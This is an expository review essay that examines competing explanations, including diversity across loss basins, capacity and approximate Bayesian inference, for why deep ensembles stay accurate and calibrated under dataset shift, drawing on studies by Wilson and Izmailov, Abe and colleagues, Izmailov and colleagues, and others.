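According to *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, an essay on the subject, many researchers first saw deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian rival whose success was a reason to give up on Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov argued the opposite in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. A Bayesian prediction averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability given the training data D:

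$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

One can evaluate only a limited number of networks. Wilson and Izmailov point out that the aim is to accurately estimate the integral that averages predictions over the posterior, which does not require describing the whole posterior faithfully. Two networks that make almost the same predictions are largely redundant, even if both are highly probable. Once the average includes a few networks from one basin of the loss surface, a network from a new basin usually improves the estimate more than another from the old one.

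For example, suppose the posterior is split equally between two basins. Networks in the first basin give a class a probability of about 0.9, and networks in the second give it about 0.3, so the correct average is about 0.6. Averaging thirty networks from the first basin still gives about 0.9, while averaging one network from each basin gives about 0.6.

The example depends on the basins having equal weight. If the first basin held 90% of the posterior probability, the correct average would be 0.84, and averaging the draws from that basin alone would come closer to it than averaging one network from each basin. A deep ensemble gives every training run equal weight, and nothing ensures that training reaches each basin in proportion to its posterior probability. According to the 2026 review, deep ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

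Wilson and Izmailov tested their argument on a small regression problem, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to approximate the exact predictive distribution. In the gaps between clusters of data points, an ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as this reference, while variational inference, which describes only one basin, was far too confident. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly brought its predictions closer to the reference. Drawing more samples from the variational approximation made hardly any difference, because the error came from the basins it left out.

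MultiSWAG combines deep ensembles with SWAG. Its separate training runs cover several basins, and its Gaussians add variety within each one. Its low NLL on strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images is consistent with the argument that this variety helps under shift, but it is underconfident on those images, which shows that a model can have too much variety.

### Ensembles confined to one basin

SWAG differs from a deep ensemble in several ways, including how accurate each sampled network is. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) describes a more controlled comparison. For CIFAR-100, the researchers trained a 20-layer residual network for 40 epochs, made five copies, and trained each for another 150 epochs with the data in a different order. After this early shared training, the copies stay in one basin but can still move apart.

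To check this, Lion and colleagues averaged the members' weights. The averaged network was 68 percentage points less accurate than the members when they had been trained independently, and about one point more accurate when they were copies, as one would expect of networks in the same basin.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. In the last two rows, the networks also learned to imitate the outputs of independently trained networks, a technique called *distillation*. Each one-basin member imitated a network from a different basin.

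| Ensemble of five | CIFAR-100, members | CIFAR-100, ensemble | Gain | Tiny ImageNet, members | Tiny ImageNet, ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 73.4 | 78.2 | 4.7 | 55.4 | 62.9 | 7.5 |
| One basin | 73.5 | 75.9 | 2.4 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 4.0 |
| Independent runs, with distillation | 75.2 | 78.4 | 3.2 | 58.7 | 63.3 | 4.6 |
| One basin, with distillation | 75.3 | 77.6 | 2.2 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 3.9 |

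Without distillation, the members were almost equally accurate, but the one-basin ensembles gained only about half as much from averaging as independent ones. This is good evidence that independent training produces more useful variety, but it also shows that one basin contains a fair amount. On the easier CIFAR-10, the one-basin ensemble reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for independent runs.

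Another variant was closer to how SWAG collects weights. Lion and colleagues fully trained one network, kept training it at a constant learning rate, and saved five versions far apart in time. Averaging their predictions gave 75.0% on CIFAR-100, slightly less than the five copies.

With distillation, the one-basin ensemble came within 0.6 points of ordinary independent runs on CIFAR-100. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough variety for a strong ensemble, but that training cannot easily find it without help from other basins. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because distillation made each member more accurate but did not increase the gain from averaging. When both kinds of ensemble used distillation, their members were equally accurate again, and independent runs still gained more from averaging.

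The tables show accuracy but not calibration. Lion and colleagues also plotted accuracy on some corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, where the distilled one-basin ensemble was about as robust as the independent one. It is not known whether the distilled ensemble was also as well calibrated.

SWAG's results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also suggest that good calibration does not require covering several basins. At the strongest corruption in the 2023 study by Seligmann and colleagues, a single SWAG model was less confident than the deep ensemble and had a lower ECE, though it was also less accurate. Networks sampled from one basin can therefore lower confidence as much as needed if the Gaussian they are drawn from is wide enough.

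### More disagreement at the same accuracy

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, varied disagreement over a wider range. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with other ImageNet classifiers and limited most comparisons to networks with 74% to 78% accuracy. Some partners differed from the ResNet-50 only in their random start, while others also differed in settings, architecture, training objective or training data. They fitted a temperature to every network before averaging so that an overconfident network could not dominate the result.

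The more the training of two networks differed, the more often only one of them was right, and the better the pair performed. The ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5% and ALIGN, a model trained on captioned web images, had 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. When the training differed this much, each network also tended to be more confident than the other on the images that only it classified correctly.

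A new random start produced the least variety of all these changes, so ordinary deep ensembles use only a small part of the variety available. But ALIGN was also trained on far more data, which probably explains some of the gain. The study supports the link between different errors and better predictions, but it measured accuracy and did not test calibration under dataset shift.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison using NLL, including on corrupted ImageNet images. They formed more than 1,000 ensembles of four networks from a pool of 304. When the members' average NLL was the same, ensembles with mixed architectures generally did slightly better than ensembles with one architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. Using better members lowered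 the ensemble's NLL by much more than the reduced disagreement raised it.

### Forcing large networks to disagree

If disagreement helps, it might seem useful to reward it during training. Abe and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 574 ensembles and four different measures of disagreement. One version of the training loss was

$$\text{NLL of the ensemble} + (1+\gamma)\times\text{Jensen gap}.$$

With γ = 0, this equals the members' average NLL, as in ordinary training. A negative γ rewards disagreement among them, and a positive γ penalises it.

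Rewarding disagreement between ensemble members raised accuracy in 73% of 86 experiments with small networks, such as an eight-layer ResNet. With large networks, it lowered accuracy in 61% of 134 experiments and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward reduced an ensemble's accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Penalising disagreement left accuracy the same or better in 74% of 149 experiments with large networks. The trends were similar for NLL, the Brier score and ECE.

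Large networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence, and disagreement on those images can only make the ensemble's predictions worse. If two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's NLL is 0.01. They can disagree much more only if one lowers its probability, for example to 0.79, which raises the ensemble's NLL to 0.12. A training reward for disagreement cannot be limited to the images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which such a reward increased disagreement.

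These experiments do not contradict the explanation based on basins, because rewarding disagreement made the individual networks worse. Independent random starts produce disagreement without this harm. The results do show that more disagreement does not always make an ensemble better.

The benefit of ensembling may also shrink as networks grow. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) proves upper and lower bounds on an ensemble's relative improvement that are linear in the ratio of the members' disagreement to their error. In its experiments, the improvement dropped sharply once the members were large enough to fit the training data perfectly. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the disagreement between independently trained graph networks was close to zero, and the small gains in NLL from ensembling them came almost entirely from more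 accurate predictions.

### Whether disagreement responds to the shift itself

A stronger version of the explanation holds that ensemble members agree on familiar data, where training constrains them, and disagree on shifted data, where it does not. Disagreement would then be a warning that no single network could give. In their 2022 paper, Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p as

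$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty is then the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions. For two members at 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the total of 0.50 consists of 0.18 from the members themselves and 0.32 from their disagreement.

The members disagreed more on shifted images, as Fort and colleagues had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the disagreement was almost the same. The differences were at most a few percentage points, and some were not statistically significant. Disagreement rose under shift because the individual networks were uncertain about more of the images.

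Disagreement between members still lowers the ensemble's confidence on those images, so this result is compatible with better calibration under shift. But it is evidence against the idea that the members together detect the shift in a way that their individual uncertainties don't.

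## Other explanations: capacity, priors and the exact posterior

Deep ensembles may do well under dataset shift for reasons other than disagreement between independently trained networks. One possible reason is size, since an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network. Ensembles may also approximate the Bayesian average over the posterior better than other methods do. The evidence on size depends on what the researchers held equal. The posterior explanation fits the results poorly, because the most careful attempts to sample the exact posterior do worse than ensembles on corrupted images.

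### Doubling the width of one network

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested the effect of network size by doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network. They trained the wider network both as an ordinary single network and with Monte Carlo dropout. On images with medium to strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the narrower ones. Ovadia and colleagues took this as a sign that the ensemble's good calibration is not simply due to higher capacity.

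Doubling the width gives a network about four times as many weights, because the number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. The ensemble in the main comparison had ten times as many weights as a single network of the original width. But the wider network was about the size of an ensemble of four, and an ensemble of five already had most of the benefit on blurred images. If size alone were responsible, the wider network should have shown some improvement. The test covers only one architecture on one dataset and doesn't show what a deeper or better-designed network would do.

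### Networks that are equally good on ordinary data

In 2022, Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble is more robust than a single network that performs equally well on ordinary test data. They compared scores on ordinary and shifted images for 137 CIFAR-10 networks, covering 32 architectures, and 78 ImageNet networks. When accuracy on shifted images is plotted against accuracy on ordinary images, the single networks fall close to a straight line. A model has *effective robustness* if it does better on shifted data than this line predicts.

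Ensembles of four networks showed no effective robustness. Abe and colleagues fitted separate lines to the ensembles and the single networks, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%. They also found no visible difference in NLL or the Brier score. Ensembles of mixed architectures and Monte Carlo dropout showed no effective robustness either.

In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single larger network, WideResNet-18-4, both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one, which is about what one would expect between two equally good ensembles.

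These results are compatible with the width test because the two studies controlled for different things. Ovadia and colleagues kept the architecture and changed its width, whereas Abe and colleagues matched performance on ordinary data and let size and architecture vary. Suppose error rates on shifted images are always 2.5 times those on ordinary images. A single network with an error of 8% on ordinary images would then have 20% under shift, and an ensemble with 6% would have 15%. If doubling the network's width left its ordinary error at 8%, its error under shift would stay at 20%, so the width test would show no benefit. But any other network with an ordinary error of 6% would also have 15% under shift.

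A single network that matches an ensemble's performance may not be the same size. If the name WideResNet-18-4 means four times the width of a ResNet-18, that network has about 16 times as many weights as one ensemble member, or four times as many as the whole ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they don't dispute that an ensemble reliably improves on its members.

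Their case is weaker for calibration than for accuracy. Among single networks, ECE on ordinary data had little correlation with ECE on shifted data, so there was no trend against which to compare ensembles. They instead used the root mean square of the gaps between accuracy and confidence. On this measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on ordinary data. The trend was linear for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet networks split into two groups depending on their architecture.

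Models with similar calibration on ordinary data can differ in calibration under shift. In the 2019 benchmark, temperature-scaled networks and ensembles were both well calibrated on the original images, but the ensembles stayed much better calibrated under strong corruption. The trend that Abe and colleagues found may therefore not extend to networks whose calibration comes from a correction after training. A larger network would also have to match the ensemble's accuracy, which temperature scaling does not improve.

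### When many small models equal one large one

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of the size explanation for a simplified kind of network. In a *random feature model*, the hidden units have random weights $\omega_i$ that training never changes, and training fits only the output weights $\theta_i$:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i, x).$$

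The model has more hidden units D than training examples, so it can fit every example exactly. Many choices of θ do this, and training picks the one with the smallest weights.

Each member of the ensemble draws its own random features. Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, $h_\infty$. With a limited number of weights, the predictions of an ensemble and a single model of the same total size are still close with high probability. Both results hold approximately when there is a small penalty on large weights.

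Since the average of the models is $h_\infty$, their variance at an input is

$$\text{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\bigr].$$

Suppose four models predict 1.6, 2.3, 1.9 and 2.2 where the infinitely wide model predicts 2.0. Their average is also 2.0 and their variance is 0.075, so a single small model typically differs from the wide one by about 0.27. The variance does not show whether 2.0 is correct. Dern and colleagues conclude that disagreement measures the expected effect of adding capacity, which is consistent with the correlated gains Abe and colleagues found.

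The diversity explanation relies on different training runs reaching separate basins of the loss. The simplified model has no separate basins, because it trains only the output weights and its loss is therefore convex. Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. Ensembles of wide enough networks also came close to a single large network, but the pattern was less pronounced than for random features.

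The theory also concerns regression, where the ensemble averages outputs instead of probabilities. If two networks give a class log-odds of 3 and −1, the average log-odds are 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, but the networks' probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, which average to 0.61. So even if a wide classifier exactly reproduced the average log-odds of many small ones, its calibration could differ from the ensemble's. The theory is therefore better evidence about accuracy than about confidence under shift.

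### Comparing ensembles with near-exact Bayesian averaging

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) is the usual reference for what exact Bayesian averaging would predict. It treats the network's weights as the position of a ball on the loss surface, gives the ball a random push, and follows its path. It then accepts or rejects the new position so that, in the long run, it samples each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step uses the gradient over the whole training set, so HMC can take hours on eight processors even for small networks.

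Seligmann and colleagues included HMC samples from earlier work in their comparison on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

| Corruption level | Accuracy | ECE | Signed error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.903 | 0.069 | +0.068 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.834 | 0.066 | +0.064 | 0.508 |
| 3 | 0.724 | 0.020 | +0.017 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.592 | 0.055 | −0.054 | 1.225 |

At level 5, the deep ensemble had much better accuracy (0.733) and NLL (0.937) than HMC, but a slightly worse ECE (0.075). HMC's lower ECE is partly a result of its underconfidence on the original images, since its signed error fell more than the ensemble's between levels 0 and 5 (by 0.122, compared with 0.078).

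Part of the accuracy gap probably arises because the HMC networks were trained without data augmentation, such as random crops and flips, which the other models in the table probably used. HMC was 0.041 less accurate than the ensemble on the original images and 0.141 less accurate at corruption level 5, so most of the gap appeared under corruption.

If ensembles did well because they approximate the posterior, methods that come closer to HMC's predictions should do better. Seligmann and colleagues measured closeness by *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of class probabilities. At corruption level 5, the total variation from HMC was 0.277 for both SWAG and dropout and 0.310 for the ensemble. SWAG and dropout were closer to HMC than the ensemble at every corruption level, but the ensemble was more accurate at every level.

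The ensemble predicted the same class as HMC more often than SWAG did at every level, which reverses their ranking by total variation. At level 5, the ensemble agreed with HMC on 71.8% of images, against 69.9% for SWAG. SWAG and HMC were both underconfident on the original images, so SWAG's lower total variation may reflect similar confidence more than agreement on the class. Neither measure shows that resembling the posterior makes a method robust.

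Abe and colleagues give another reason not to treat ensemble members as posterior samples. In a case where they could compute the exact posterior, its predictions varied more on unfamiliar inputs, even after they accounted for noise in the observations. Disagreement among their ensemble members, however, hardly changed in response to the shift itself. Dern and colleagues add that the variance of their ensembles matches the usual Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under the assumption that the random features are Gaussian.

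### Why exact averaging can fail under shift

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why near-exact Bayesian averaging, done with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), can do worse than a single network. At the strongest level of pixelation, a 20-layer residual network classified 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with HMC and 69% with ordinary training. On the original images, HMC was more than five percentage points better.

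The simplest case of their explanation involves pixels that never change. In MNIST, the corners of every training image are black, with a brightness of zero. A weight connected to a corner pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the training loss. If $w$ is such a weight and the prior treats it as independent of the others, then

$$p(w \mid D) = p(w).$$

The data do not constrain this weight, so its value in each posterior sample is a random draw from the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks it towards zero.

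The difference appears when corruption brightens the corners. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 such weights, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and fog raises the pixels to a brightness of 0.5. The extra signal to the unit then has a standard deviation of 0.5 across posterior samples, while a network whose corner weights are zero receives no extra signal. Averaging over samples doesn't cancel this noise, because the network is nonlinear. A ReLU unit whose input would otherwise be zero has an average output of 0.2.

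The same problem arises whenever training inputs satisfy a linear relation. If two features always add up to 1, adding t to both of their weights and subtracting t from the bias changes no output on the training data, so t varies randomly across posterior samples. If the features add up to 1.5 at test time, the signal shifts by 0.5t. More training data of the same kind doesn't help, because the relation still holds in it. In convolutional networks, the relations that matter are those within the small patches each filter covers.

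Izmailov and colleagues confirmed the prediction on MNIST by adding noise in selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the digits vary least hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the single network. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, both were about equally robust. The explanation also fits HMC's results on different corruptions. HMC was especially weak on images with random noise, which breaks relations between neighbouring pixels, and more competitive on rotated or shifted images, where those relations are mostly preserved.

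The failure extends beyond artificial corruption to shifts between datasets. With a convolutional network trained on MNIST and tested on house numbers from SVHN, HMC was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than a single network or an ensemble. With training on CIFAR-10 and testing on STL-10, HMC beat the single network but was well behind the ensemble. This second test used only the nine classes that the datasets share, which excluded STL-10's monkey images.

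### Why SWAG and ensembles escape

Deep ensembles largely avoid this problem because each member is an ordinary trained network. Weight decay pulls the unused weights towards zero in every member, so the corner pixels don't affect their predictions. At a constant learning rate of 0.05 and a weight decay of 0.0005, about 117,000 training steps reduce an unused weight to 5% of its starting value. Izmailov and colleagues note that unused weights would keep their starting values without weight decay. An ensemble would then contain random values much like those in the posterior samples.

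SWAG avoids this problem because unused weights receive no signal from the data and barely move during the final phase of training, so its Gaussian is very narrow in those directions. Dropout also starts from ordinary training. All three methods are more robust here because they do not reproduce the posterior.

This account explains why near-exact averaging loses accuracy under shift, but not why an ensemble is better calibrated than one of its members. A single network with weight decay ignores the unused directions just as well, so the ensemble's advantage must come from something else.

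The fault may lie in the prior more than in Bayesian averaging. Izmailov and colleagues replaced the first layer's usual prior with one that keeps the weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs don't vary. The new prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles, especially on SVHN and STL-10, but it was still worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

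### Doubts about the reference samples

HMC is exact only if it runs long enough, and it may not have here. For their experiments on small networks, Izmailov and colleagues ran a single chain of 100 iterations and discarded the first ten. With one chain, they couldn't tell whether a second would have reached other parts of the posterior. Seligmann and colleagues report that the samples they used have been criticized because different chains made rather different predictions, whereas chains that had each covered the whole posterior would agree.

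This makes the measured distances to HMC less informative, since a method could be close to these samples but far from the true posterior. The accuracy of 0.592 at level 5 may also differ from what the exact posterior would achieve. The argument about unused weights is more secure because Izmailov and colleagues prove it for the exact posterior, though the proof doesn't show how large the effect would be in a deep network.

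### Ensembles as empirical Bayes

In *empirical Bayes*, the user chooses the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) defends the Bayesian interpretation of ensembles by showing that a deep ensemble is an exact Bayesian average under such a prior.

Their criterion is the *marginal likelihood*, the average probability that networks drawn from the prior π give to the training data:

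$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\bigl[p(D \mid \theta)\bigr].$$

If the prior can take any form, the highest value comes from putting all its probability on networks that fit the training data as well as possible. These networks all have the same likelihood c, so the posterior equals the prior:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D) \propto \pi(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta) = c\,\pi(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta).$$

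An ensemble of M such networks corresponds to a prior that assigns probability 1/M to each of them and zero to every other network. The posterior is the same as the prior, so averaging the members' predictions is exact Bayesian averaging.

For example, suppose networks A and B each give the training data a probability of 0.02, and network C gives them 0.005. A prior split equally among all three has a marginal likelihood of 0.015. Splitting it equally between A and B raises the marginal likelihood to 0.02, but the posterior gives each of them a probability of one half.

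But a prior that puts all its probability on A also reaches 0.02, so a single network satisfies the criterion as well as an ensemble does. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues write that their result helps to explain why ensembles perform well, but the criterion gives no reason to prefer five networks to one. They also state a more modest aim for the paper, which is to establish the formal connection and link it to existing work.

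The proof also assumes that all members fit the training data equally well, which is only approximately true of real networks. With 50,000 training images, a difference of 0.001 in average training NLL makes one network's likelihood $e^{50}$ times the other's, or about 5 × 10²¹. If both networks had equal prior probability, the posterior would give almost no weight to the worse one, whereas a deep ensemble still weights them equally.

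The criterion also does not favour networks that are robust to shift. Weights on pixels that are always black have no effect on the likelihood, so networks with random values for those weights satisfy the criterion as well as networks with zeros. Ensembles avoid these random values because of weight decay, which the empirical Bayes argument does not include.
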